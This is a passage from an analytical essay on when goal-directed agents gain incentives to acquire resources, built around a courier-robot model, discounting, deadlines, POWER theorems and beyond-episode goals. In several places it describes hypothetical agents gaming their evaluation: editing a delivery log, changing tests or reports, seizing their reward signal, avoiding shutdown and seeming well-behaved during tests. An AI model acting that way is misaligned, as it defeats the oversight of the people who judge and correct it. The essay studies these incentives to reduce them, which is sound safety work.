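Before 5 pm, however, the incentive is as strong as ever. A four-step delivery with a deadline seven steps away leaves three steps for fetching batteries or rereading labels, and a deadline 200 steps away leaves 196. *Superintelligence 12* makes the related point that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make investment in infrastructure less valuable than direct work. Whether a time horizon is short depends on how fast the agent is. A wheeled robot can't do much in ten minutes, but a software agent could send thousands of requests for computing power in that time.

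Now suppose the delivery deadline is still 5 pm, but the reward depends on what a clerk records after checking the desk at 9 the next morning. If 99% of parcels are on the right desk at 5 pm and the cleaners move 2% of those overnight, the clerk will find about 97% there. The robot can gain up to two percentage points by guarding the parcel until morning, so the delivery deadline has not ended the incentive. It could gain three points by ensuring that the clerk always records a success, for example by editing the delivery log, because this would also turn the original failures into successes.

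In Bostrom's extreme version of this, as IEET describes it, an AI aims to maximise its own future reward signal. It could seize control of the signal, set it to its maximum, and then use every available resource to keep it there. The courier's clerk makes only one entry, so the incentive is much smaller and ends when the entry is final. But adding an inspection to make an agent more accountable also gives the agent a reason to influence the inspection.

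Another possible fix is to give the AI a goal that renews, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. The AI could slightly reduce the risk of a miscount by taking over all the world's resources to recount this year's paperclips. But people might resist and win, or the upheaval might cause a natural disaster. Either outcome could ruin next year's production, and either is more likely than an error that has survived thousands of recounts. The AI should therefore stop counting and start the next batch.

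The argument is fairly convincing that renewing the goal gives the AI a reason to stop checking its past work, but it depends on next year's paperclips already affecting the AI's choices this year. If they do, anything that improves production for years to come also becomes more valuable. Suppose the courier robot has one parcel a day for 250 days. At a 95% success rate, it delivers 237.5 parcels on average. If it spends the first ten days building up a store of batteries and delivers nothing, then succeeds 99% of the time, it delivers 237.6. With only one parcel to deliver, skipping the delivery to prepare would make no sense, so renewing the goal gives the robot a much better reason to stock up.

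The threat of resistance can also give an agent a reason to avoid conflict if it expects to lose, or to make itself harder to stop if it expects people to interfere with next year's work whatever it does.

### Reaching the desk and staying there

Because the cauldron leaks, it matters whether "fill the cauldron" means that the water must reach the brim once or stay there. Yudkowsky's broom builds several other brooms so that the cauldron will still be full if something happens to the first one. Such helpers are useful for reaching a goal once, but much more useful when the result has to last.

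Suppose the courier earns 1 for every step that the parcel is on the desk, with no final step and a discount factor γ of 0.99. If the parcel could never move, the total would be worth 100 from the moment it arrived. Now let q be the chance at each step that someone takes the parcel away for good. The value V of having it on the desk is the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of its still being there at the next:

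V = 1 + γ × (1 − q) × V, so V = 1 / (1 − γ × (1 − q)).

V is about 50 at q = 1% and about 91 at q = 0.1%, so a locking tray that cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% would nearly double the value of the delivery. The table shows the longest detour the robot could accept to fetch such protection before delivering the parcel, assuming it is certain to reach the desk either way.

| Risk of losing the parcel at each step | Value once delivered | Longest worthwhile detour |
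|---|---|---|
| 1% (no protection) | 50 | – |
| 0.5% | 67 | 28 steps |
| 0.1% | 91 | 59 steps |
| 0 | 100 | 68 steps |

If the agent were rewarded only once, on arrival, and were certain to arrive, even a one-step detour would be a waste. With that single reward, the same γ, and the earlier success rates of 95% and 99%, a detour for the spare battery would be worthwhile only up to four steps. The desk is equally close and easy to reach in every case. The 59-step detour makes sense because the agent still has so much to lose after it arrives.

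The robot can do better still by delivering the parcel first and then going for the tray, since the parcel earns rewards while the robot is away. After a 59-step trip, the parcel has about a 55% chance of still being on the desk, and discounting also cuts the value of protecting it by nearly half. The trip still raises the value of the delivery from about 50 to about 63. Because there is no penalty for driving, a trip of any length adds some value. Someone who watched the robot go straight to the desk could easily conclude that it would not seek resources, even though it would go for the tray next.

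The incentive to protect the parcel depends heavily on whether its loss is permanent. If the robot can always put the parcel back after four steps without reward, a 1% risk of loss reduces the value only from 100 to about 96. A detour of more than three steps would then not be worthwhile, even if it protected the parcel perfectly. Making losses easy to reverse is therefore a good way to weaken the incentive to guard against them. However, the robot can put the parcel back only while it has charge, access to the office and permission to keep running, so some of the incentive shifts from protecting the parcel to protecting these conditions.

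### Questions to ask of a goal

Suppose a bug-fixing agent is told only to stop a program from crashing. Anyone judging the agent should first find out **what earns the reward**, which might be passing a set of tests or the actual absence of crashes. An agent rewarded for passing the tests gains nothing by looking for crashes they don't cover.

**Who or what decides** whether the agent has succeeded matters as much. If a script outside the agent's reach runs the tests, the agent can raise its score only by changing the code. If the agent runs the tests itself and reports the result, it may be able to change the tests or the report, and broader permissions would help it do either.

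The person judging success should also ask when the decision is made and whether anything after that moment counts. If the reward depends on how many crashes users report in the following month, the agent has a reason to keep its access to the live system for that month, and it may gain by making crashes harder to report. A developer who wants the job to end at submission can save a copy of the code at that moment, test only that copy, and make the result final.

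## How strongly the agent discounts delay

Discounting makes a late delivery worth less, so it can give the courier robot a reason to skip a battery that would have improved its chances. As before, a detour of d extra steps pays when γ^d × p1 is greater than p0. The trip to the store room takes 3 extra steps and raises the success rate from 95% to 99%, so its break-even discount factor is

γ = (0.95 / 0.99)^(1/3) ≈ 0.986.

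The robot does better by fetching the battery if its discount factor is above about 0.986, and by going straight to the desk if it is below. At 0.986, each step of delay removes about 1.4% of the reward. This is close to the break-even penalty of 0.013 per step in the undiscounted case, because a small discount and a small step penalty affect an agent with a single yes-or-no reward in almost the same way.

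If the delivery is easier, much less discounting is enough to make the battery not worth fetching. Suppose the direct route succeeds 99.9% of the time and the battery raises this to 99.99%. The battery prevents nine failures in ten, but the break-even discount factor is about 0.9997. A robot with γ = 0.999, which most people would call very patient, should therefore skip the battery.

For a hard delivery, which succeeds 50% of the time without the battery and 90% with it, the break-even discount factor is only 0.82. Developers usually train a goal-conditioned agent with the same discount factor for all its goals. If γ = 0.9 for every delivery, the courier has a reason to visit the store room before hard deliveries but not before easy ones. It might still carry the habit over to easy ones, depending on what it learns in training.

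The break-even point also depends on the robot's other options. The wider corridor from the earlier example takes 5 steps and succeeds 98% of the time. With all three plans available, the shortest route is best when γ is below about 0.969, the wider corridor is best from there to about 0.995, and fetching the battery is best above that. At γ = 0.98, the robot would take the wider corridor, which is more reliable than the shortest route, and would still have no reason to enter the store room.

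### The longest detour that could pay

A developer can also set a limit on detours without knowing what the resource does. As the basic comparison showed, even a resource that made success certain would pay only if γ^d were greater than p0. Taking logarithms gives d × ln(γ) > ln(p0). Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(γ) reverses the inequality:

d < ln(p0) / ln(γ).

The table gives this limit in steps.

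| Success by direct route | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6 | 69 | 693 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 5.1 | 51 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.99, the courier could justify a detour of at most 5 steps, even for a resource that made success certain. If the direct route already worked 99.9% of the time, the limit would be a tenth of a step, so even a one-step detour would be too long. When p0 and γ are both close to 1, the limit is roughly the direct route's failure rate divided by the share of the reward lost per step. For the courier, that is 0.05 / 0.01, or 5.

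No detour of one step or more can therefore benefit the agent if γ is no higher than p0. This rule is convenient for modest goals because a developer can measure p0 by running the agent without extra resources. If the agent fails once in a million attempts, a discount factor of 0.9999 is low enough to rule out all such detours, but if it fails one time in five, γ has to be 0.8 or less.

In this formula, d is the net delay, after subtracting any time the resource saves. Suppose the desk is 60 steps away and a more powerful battery would double the robot's speed. Fetching the battery takes 3 steps and the trip takes 30, so the parcel arrives after 33 steps. With a 95% success rate either way and γ = 0.99, the expected reward rises from 0.52 to 0.68. An undiscounted agent would gain nothing from this battery. Discounting therefore weakens the incentive to acquire resources that add reliability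 and strengthens it for those that add speed. The added incentive to acquire speed is mostly a concern for longer tasks, because nearby goals leave less time to save.

### As the discount factor approaches 1

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the courier's result for tasks with a limited number of steps and a single reward of 1 for success. If the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, the best policies stop changing once the discount factor rises above some threshold below 1. Those policies have the highest possible chance of success, and among equally successful policies they take the fewest steps on average when they succeed. The threshold is called the Blackwell discount factor, and for the courier with three plans it is about 0.995.

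When the discount factor is above the threshold, the agent uses speed only to break ties, as Kolobov and colleagues' Everest climbers do with cost. Below the threshold, it may prefer a quicker plan that fails more often. The threshold moves closer to 1 as the differences between plans shrink, so it tends to be high for an easy goal. The developer of a modest agent therefore has a wide range of discount factors that would keep it on the direct route.

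Ayoub and colleagues want shorter answers without a loss of accuracy, so they choose the other side of the threshold. They trained language models on mathematics problems and discounted the reward for a correct answer more when the reasoning was longer. On a set of grade-school problems, one model's average response fell from 218 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91%. In a separate test of a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened responses further but could also reduce accuracy.

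Their practical advice is to lower γ as far as possible without reducing training accuracy. For the courier, this would mean a value just above 0.995, at which it still fetches the battery, because skipping it would reduce the success rate from 99% to 98%. Discounting tuned this way removes only steps that don't help, except that it might also remove the detour on the easiest deliveries, where a gain of 0.0009 would be hard to detect in a training run. A developer who wants to keep an agent from acquiring useful resources must therefore accept a lower success rate.

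Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) give another example of discounting changing what a model learns in *GEM*, an open-source set of training environments for language-model agents. Their agent had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learned whether the hidden number was higher or lower. Models trained with lower discount factors took fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 needed when halving the range each time. Information was the only resource the agent could acquire, and with heavier discounting the model learned to take fewer turns collecting it.

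### POWER and the count of reward functions

All these calculations assume a known goal. The theorems of Turner and colleagues, which people often cite as evidence about agents in general, concern actions that are optimal for most goals. Their theory starts with an environment that has states, actions and rules for moving between states, but no rewards. A reward function then assigns each state a number, the reward the agent earns for each step it spends there.

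Their main example has a starting point with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. The other two lead to a left room and a right room, each with an entrance and two corners. In the right room, the agent can stay in either corner indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in only one corner and can visit the other at most every second step.

The exact formula for POWER in a state s is

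POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) / γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect starting from s, and the average is over reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

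Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In the shutdown state the agent has no choices, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. From a corner of the right room, it can settle in whichever corner pays more. Its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. In the left room, from the corner where it can stay, its POWER is

(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ).

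When γ is close to 0, this is also about 2/3, since an agent that cares only about the next step has the same choice of two corners in both rooms. Raising γ toward 1 in the same rooms lowers it to about 0.58, because being unable to stay in the better corner matters more to a patient agent.

These averages depend on the choice of reward functions. If only the shutdown state gave reward, that state would have the most POWER. To avoid relying on one choice, Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging a reward function's values among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour right over left if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements strictly favour right as strictly favour left.

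The proof pairs each rearrangement of the rewards that favors left with one that favors right. If going left is strictly better under some reward function, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes going right strictly better, because the agent can do everything in the right room that it could do in the left. So at least as many rearrangements favor right as favor left. More can favor right because the right room also lets the agent do things it can't do in the left. For example, if the left corner where the agent can't stay and one right corner each give a reward of 1, an agent in the right room can earn 1 on every step, while an agent in the left room can earn 1 only on every second step.

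The result is much weaker when the goal is to reach a single state. Suppose one state has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. The best direction is toward the room that contains the rewarded state. Each room has three states, so left and right are each best for three of the possible goals, which still satisfies the definition of "most". The right room's extra flexibility helps only an agent that cares about several states, so it doesn't help a courier who has one parcel to deliver to one desk.

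### Results for every discount factor and for γ = 1

The comparison between the two rooms holds at every discount factor from 0 to 1. This requires one branch of the environment to contain a full copy of the other, including the time it takes to reach each state. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries "hard-to-satisfy". A real store room and corridor would almost never match step for step.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its more widely applicable theorems for an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, which it treats as the case γ = 1. That average depends on where the agent ends up, not on how long it takes to get there. The theorems show that for most reward functions, the agent tends to end up in the part of the environment with more places or cycles where it can remain. Shutdown is only one such place, so for most reward functions the agent does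 better by avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, immediately dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes available.

The courier fits this framework if delivery moves it permanently into a state that earns 1 per step. Its average reward is then p, its chance of ending up in that state. The three steps to the store room don't affect an average over infinitely many steps, so the incentive is the same as in the undiscounted comparison.

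Part of this also holds for agents that discount very slightly. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work the proof of a similar result about which actions are optimal. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad adds that it takes a further argument to get from a result about avoiding shutdown to any conclusion about disempowering people.

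*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) reports a similar dependence on patience. It considers the goals an agent might have learned that are consistent with its training. As the discount factor rises, a larger proportion of these goals would lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The paper lists a high discount factor among its simplifying assumptions.

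### When the more powerful position is a detour

An action can lead to more POWER and still be optimal for only a minority of goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, with γ = 1 and random rewards between 0 and 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and the second is optimal for two thirds.

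*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post that corrects an earlier interpretation of the theory, illustrates this structure with a choice of careers. Someone can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and still lets them go to college afterward. Trade school therefore leaves three careers open, while college leaves only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, the person should go straight to college two times out of three, because trade school would only delay a career that college leads to.

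The delay matters even though γ is 1, because Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at γ = 1 as the ones that remain optimal as γ rises towards 1. When two routes lead to the same reward, any discount favours the shorter one. The post concludes that powerful states are sometimes "just too out-of-the-way", and that some of its earlier claims hold only as γ approaches 1.

The courier's situation resembles the career choice. Visiting the store room leaves more deliveries within reach, but the robot already has an address and can get there without a battery. If both routes were certain to succeed, even the slightest discount would send it straight to the desk. Fetching the battery could be worth the delay only because of the 5% failure rate, which a count of the goals each branch could serve doesn't include.

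Suppose the left corridor leads to two desks and the right corridor leads to five. Going right is best for five of the seven addresses, but a courier robot with a parcel for a desk on the left should still go left. If both corridors lead to the parcel's desk with equal speed and reliability, the robot has no reason to prefer either. The theorems vary the goal, but the robot has one fixed goal, which may be reachable from every branch if it is easy. The robot's choice then depends on p0, p1, d and γ.

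POWER becomes more relevant if the robot has to prepare before it learns its next delivery address. While waiting between jobs, it may gain by standing near a junction or charging fully, because either would help with many possible deliveries. But it has an incentive to do so only if the score for its current choices includes those later jobs.

### How patience changes which positions have POWER

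A robot on a three-by-three grid illustrates the role of γ. At each step it can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Each square has a random reward between 0 and 1. From a corner the robot can be on any of three squares after one step, and from the centre it can be on any of five. When γ is close to 0, only the reward on the next square matters, so POWER is 3/4 in the corner and 5/6 in the centre. When γ is close to 1, POWER is close to 9/10 on every square, because the robot can walk to the best of the nine squares from anywhere.

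In simulated mazes, an agent with γ = 0.01 has roughly the same POWER at every junction, less in corridors and least at dead ends. At γ = 0.99, POWER is highest around the few junctions near the middle of the maze. Two junctions may have the same number of exits, but one may be at most 7 steps from any square while the other is at least 10 steps from the far corner. This difference matters to a patient agent but hardly at all to an impatient one. If several patient agents shared a maze, they might compete for the same few positions.

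However, this clustering is relative to the other squares at the same discount factor. POWER rises everywhere as γ rises, and the gaps between squares can become tiny. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards range from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring squares therefore differ by at most 0.01. A patient agent loses little from being in a poor position if it can walk to a better one, but it can lose much more from a mistake it can't undo.

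*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on the same theory, describes both extremes. When γ is 0 and the results of the agent's next moves are certain, the most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate options. When γ is 1, the agent's moves can preserve or reduce its POWER but can't increase it on average, because the agent could already reach anything it can reach after moving. No action then seeks more POWER than staying put, if the agent can do so. By this measure, a robot that is certain it can fetch a battery at any time gains nothing by holding one now.

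The mazes also contain no batteries, money or permissions. They show how patience changes the value of a position for an agent with an unknown goal, but they don't show that a patient courier will stock up on resources before an easy delivery.

A low discount factor is different from an inability to plan far ahead, although people call both short-sightedness. A reply beneath the *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* post draws this distinction and says that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. A chess player who can't see as far as checkmate tries to keep many good moves available. An agent with a short planning horizon might likewise gather resources because it can't tell which ones it will need, while an agent that discounts heavily may see exactly how a resource would help but pass it up because the benefit would come too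 late. Limiting how far an agent can plan is therefore a poor substitute for making it impatient.

### Resources that cost little or no delay

Discounting discourages the robot from acquiring a resource only if doing so delays the delivery. It has no effect on a resource that takes no extra steps, such as the spare battery on the courier's dock. The same is true if the robot has to wait 3 steps for a lift and can fetch a battery from the store room beside it in that time. The robot could also ask a second robot to bring a battery to a point along its route. Even if sending the message took one step, at γ = 0.99 the expected reward would rise from 0.95 to 0.98, before discounting for the route itself. A developer who measures d by the distance to the store room would miss all of these cases.

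A software agent can start a large computing job and continue with its task while the job runs. If the discount applies to the agent's own steps, waiting overnight for a result may count as only one step.

A discount based on clock time has the opposite weakness. Suppose a reward loses half its value with every hour of delay. For an agent that already succeeds 95% of the time, the longest detour that could raise its expected reward is about 4.4 minutes. A program that sends 100 requests per second could send more than 26,000 in that time. At a 99.9% success rate, the limit falls to about 5 seconds, enough for roughly 500 requests. A discount that seems steep to people may therefore barely restrain a fast agent.

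Counting each request as a step solves this particular problem, because the limit then allows the same number of requests however fast the agent runs. But it doesn't give people more time to react. The agent may make five requests in a twentieth of a second, and any one of them could be for access it shouldn't have.

### Language models usually train without a discount

A more basic problem is that developers may not use a discount at all. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, reports that nearly all frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. A response has a limited length and usually earns one reward at the end, so the total stays finite without discounting. Discounting each token would also heavily penalise long answers relative to short ones. At γ = 0.99, a correct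 answer after 1,000 tokens would earn only about 0.00004 of its undiscounted reward. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives avoiding this penalty as the reason for the usual setting.

Individual training reports follow the same practice. *VAPO* (2025), a method for training models on advanced reasoning, sets γ to 1.0. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They give a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for anything else, as in the courier's simple reward scheme. They note that researchers typically consider the settings they used suboptimal in traditional reinforcement learning, but they found them ideal for training reasoning models at scale. Average response length grew along with the reward during training. This is what one would expect when extra steps carry no penalty and sometimes help,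 although writing longer answers is not the same as stockpiling batteries.

*StraTA* (2026) also sets γ to 1 when training agents on long, multi-turn tasks, because the environment usually rewards only the final outcome. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a model by comparing the rewards of several attempts at the same task. Researchers often apply it to agents by treating the whole interaction as one action. Liu and colleagues explain that this effectively fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO to train separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, before combining them into one model. If its developers treated each agent task as a single action, only an explicit penalty for length or delay would have given the agent expert a reason to finish quickly.

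One exception is *Kevin* (2025), a model that writes and repeatedly improves code for graphics processors. It learned with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8 between turns, and the lower value worked best over eight turns when the developers added up the scores of later attempts. These discounts are very steep, but they apply per turn, so a model can do a lot of work within one turn without losing any reward.

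*Back to the Definition* (2026) compares discount factors (γ) from 0.8 to 0.99 for agents trained on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 increased the household score from 95.6 to 96.9 and the shopping score from 76.3 to 81.0. The paper attributes this to more of the final reward reaching the early steps that helped to earn it. Developers therefore have a reason to keep γ high even if they don't want a patient agent. A smaller γ lowered the score less on the household tasks, where the agent nearly always succeeded anyway, than on the harder shopping tasks. This suggests that discounting reduces performance least on the kind of modest goal where it also does most to remove the incentive for a detour.

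We therefore can't assume that discounting will keep a language-model agent on the direct route. The training report may state γ, or the developers may have penalised length in some other way. Liu and colleagues note that researchers using GRPO often encourage efficient behaviour by adjusting the maximum number of turns. Success after that limit earns nothing, but success at any point before it earns the same reward, so the agent can use all its turns without losing reward.

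## How long the episode lasts

Suppose the courier robot has a hard deadline instead of discounting. It earns 1 if the parcel arrives within T steps and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for driving. The direct route takes 4 steps, so a detour of up to T − 4 extra steps doesn't reduce the reward, but a longer one makes the delivery fail. The trip to the store room adds 3 steps, so a deadline of 6 steps or fewer rules it out, however much the battery would help.

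### Time for a detour or a second try

A longer deadline allows time to fetch the battery, but also time to try again, which may make the battery unnecessary. If a failed attempt does no lasting harm, every attempt takes 4 steps whether or not it succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.05^n without the battery and 1 − 0.01^n with it.

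| Steps available | Direct attempts only | Battery first | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 95% (1 attempt) | does not fit | Direct |
| 7 | 95% (1 attempt) | 99% (1 attempt) | Battery, by 4 points |
| 8 to 10 | 99.75% (2 attempts) | 99% (1 attempt) | Direct, by 0.75 points |
| 11 | 99.75% (2 attempts) | 99.99% (2 attempts) | Battery, by 0.24 points |
| 12 to 14 | 99.9875% (3 attempts) | 99.99% (2 attempts) | Battery, by 0.0025 points |
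| 15 | 99.9875% (3 attempts) | 99.9999% (3 attempts) | Battery, by 0.0124 points |

The better plan changes three times between 6 and 11 steps. A developer who looked only at a 7-step deadline would find a strong reason to visit the store room, but that reason disappears at 8 steps. From 11 steps onwards, the battery plan is always better, but its advantage is very small. At 12 steps it adds one successful delivery in 40,000, and a penalty of 0.00001 per step would cancel that gain.

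With 11 steps, the robot can also try the direct route first and fetch the battery only if that fails. This strategy succeeds 99.95% of the time and takes 4.4 steps on average. Fetching the battery first is slightly more reliable, at 99.99%, but takes about 7 steps, so trying the direct route first is better if the penalty per step is above about 0.00015. The robot has much less reason to fetch a battery in advance when it has time to get one in the rare cases where the direct route fails.

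All this depends on how often a second attempt succeeds after the first fails. Two direct attempts beat one attempt with the battery only if that happens more than 80% of the time. If the same obstruction stops the robot every time, its success rate without the battery stays at 95% under any deadline, and the battery adds 4 percentage points to it whenever the deadline is 7 steps or more. The same is true if the first failure is permanent, for instance if the robot runs out of charge in the corridor. A coding agent whose download timed out can try again, but one that lacks permission to read a file will fail every time, and a longer deadline only gives it more time to look for a way around the restriction.

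Slack is also less useful when the agent can't be sure how long the job will take. Suppose the deadline is 7 steps, and the drive to the desk takes 4 steps 90% of the time and 7 steps otherwise. A robot that fetches the battery first will be late on the slow trips, so its success rate falls to about 89%. The direct route still succeeds 95% of the time, so the robot now has a good reason to set off at once.

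The developer of the robot in the table should set a deadline of 8 steps, which allows two attempts and gives the robot no reason to fetch the battery. With that deadline, the robot would still benefit from a resource that took one step to collect and raised the success rate of a single attempt above 99.75%.

### Working back from the deadline

Backward induction is a way to find the best plan under a deadline by starting at the end. It finds the best action for the last step, then for the step before that, and so on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper on training agents with short horizons, use this rule:

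V_t(s) = max over a of E[r_t(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′)], with V_T(s) = 0.

V_t(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from time t onwards if it is in state s. The agent takes action a, receives the immediate reward r_t(s, a), and moves to state s′. Resources add to V_t(s) only through the reward the agent can still use them to earn. The value at time T is zero, so a robot with forty batteries at the deadline scores no better than a robot with none.

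A battery the courier already holds can become more valuable as the deadline approaches, before its value drops to zero. With 8 to 10 steps left, the battery adds only 0.24 percentage points to the chance of success, because the courier has time for a second attempt. With 4 to 6 steps left, there are fewer chances to retry, and it adds 4 points. With fewer than 4 steps left, it adds nothing, because the courier can't finish a delivery.

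Fetching a battery stops being worthwhile sooner, when fewer than 7 steps remain. If the store room is locked and the key takes 2 steps to collect, the key is useless with fewer than 9 steps left. Longer chains of preparation have to start earlier, so a short episode removes the incentive for them first. An example is earning money to rent computing power to search for a better route.

If the final value is set to zero, an agent near its deadline has no reason to hoard resources, but it also has no reason to avoid using them up. The courier would gain from draining a shared charger if that made its last attempt slightly more likely to succeed, even if the next robot needed the charge.

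The agent also has to know when the deadline is. If an episode instead has a 1% chance of ending at each step, the agent's best plan is the same as with a discount factor of 0.99.

### Resources that produce more resources

The model that Benson-Tilsen and Soares use to prove their theorems centers on chains of resources, in which the agent uses some resources to obtain others. The universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions are possible there, and an action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource because it lets the agent convert some resources into others. The agent's last action must be to halt, and its utility depends only on the state of the universe at that point.

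The theorems depend on a "cheap lunch", Benson-Tilsen and Soares's term for a series of actions in one region that uses borrowed resources, returns them all, and produces something extra along the way. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that the agent can start without borrowing anything.

In their worked example, the Bit Universe, every region is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (used up). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, permanently turning it into an X, to gain a unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. As long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits, every best plan burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

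To see why, suppose the agent halts with two unburned bits in the region it doesn't care about, while a 0 remains somewhere else. It could have burned one of the two and used the energy to turn the 0 into a 1, so its plan wasn't the best. (A similar swap covers the case where no 0 remains.) This argument assumes the agent has time for a few more actions, which it may not have under a deadline. The agent can burn at most one bit per region per step, and it can't use energy gained on the last step. With 10 steps and no energy to start with, it can use at most 9 bits from the region it doesn't care about, whether that region holds 20 or 20 million.

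A deadline also affects whether an agent benefits from resources that produce returns slowly, such as the solar panels mentioned earlier. Suppose the agent uses 10 units of charge to get a panel that produces 1 unit per step. It loses charge overall if the episode has fewer than 10 steps left, and gains 990 units if it has 1,000. Reinvestment makes the length of the episode matter even more. An agent that could double its stock every 10 steps would have 4 times as much after 20 steps and about 1,000 times as much after 100.

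For the courier, though, a thousand batteries are hardly better than one. The theorem that every best plan gathers resources requires a strict improvement. In the retry table, the battery gives a strict improvement at 7 steps, none at 8 to 10, and only a slight one at 12. A long episode makes it possible to accumulate resources, but the bounded goal still limits their value.

A deadline is less protective in the model than it is for the courier, for two reasons. First, the agent acts in every region at once, so gathering resources in one place never delays its work in another. A robot with a single body can't do that, but a software agent running several jobs in parallel often can. Second, some resources effectively extend the deadline. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing computing power as something that lets an agent act more often. A coding agent with an hour to fix a bug could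 make twice as many attempts if it worked twice as fast.

### Goals that outlast the episode

So far the robot has had no reason to care about anything after the deadline. It might have one if its score is settled later, as with the clerk's morning inspection, or if training has given it a goal that extends past the end of the episode. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* calls this kind of goal a beyond-episode goal.

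Whether a goal is beyond-episode depends on what counts as an episode, and Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings. The intuitive episode is the natural unit the developers have chosen, such as one chess game or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which training directly penalises the model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens later can affect training, but it may be much shorter. Carlsmith defines beyond-episode goals using the incentivized episode, and developers can't simply infer its length from their own schedule.

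*Scheming AIs* illustrates the gap with an agent that chooses each day between 1 point for itself and 10 points for the next day's agent. If training really treats each day as separate, the agent should learn to take the 1 point. In 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method did so, but some trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, learned to help the next day's agent almost 90% of the time. An agent that usually cooperates tends to start its days with the extra 10 points, and the running estimate can attribute those points to cooperation. A courier trained this way might learn to leave a charged battery on the dock for the next day, even though its developers treat every delivery as a separate episode.

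Selection by the developers can have a similar effect. Suppose they train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to prepare for the last one would have an advantage.

Even if training never rewards anything beyond the episode, the model may learn a goal without an end date. Carlsmith's basic reason is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes for a mathematics problem may learn to want the problem solved, and that goal doesn't expire after five minutes. Human evolution is a loose precedent, since it has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who plan for the next trillion.

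How a model tracks time adds to the uncertainty. Carlsmith contrasts calendar time with what might be called model time, measured in simulated steps, clicks or words of text. A model may learn that it has 100 clicks to finish a task without learning how long that is. Training may pause, a simulation may run at different speeds, and a user may take hours to reply. For a goal to end with the episode, the limit the model has learned must match the right stretch of calendar time. The courier, for example, might learn to stop after 12 wheel commands, which could take a minute or all day. Carlsmith thinks this possible mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely.

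The main reason to doubt that a model will develop such goals is that training doesn't directly push it towards them, and penalises them when they interfere with the task. If the mathematics model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it gets no reward. Developers can also test for such goals by offering a model that collects gold coins the chance to give up coins now for more coins after the episode. They can then train the model not to accept. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method if developers use it before the model understands that it is in training. After that, the model might turn down the offer because it expects to get more coins by seeming well-behaved.

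A goal can also be limited to the episode without mentioning episodes. If a model's only goal is for its answer to be honest, nothing that happens after it answers affects whether it met that goal.

With a modest goal, the incentive to acquire resources depends heavily on which beyond-episode goal the agent has learned. If the courier robot's goal is for this one parcel to arrive eventually, the goal is still bounded. The robot would gain from continuing to run after a failed delivery, but it would also have plenty of time to retry, so a stock of batteries would usually add little. If its goal is for parcels to keep arriving, its short jobs have become one long job. It is then closer to the robot with 250 daily deliveries, which benefited from ten days of preparation.

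### Two designs with short horizons

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed an early design, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), meant to use the end of the episode as a safety measure. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward. It chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

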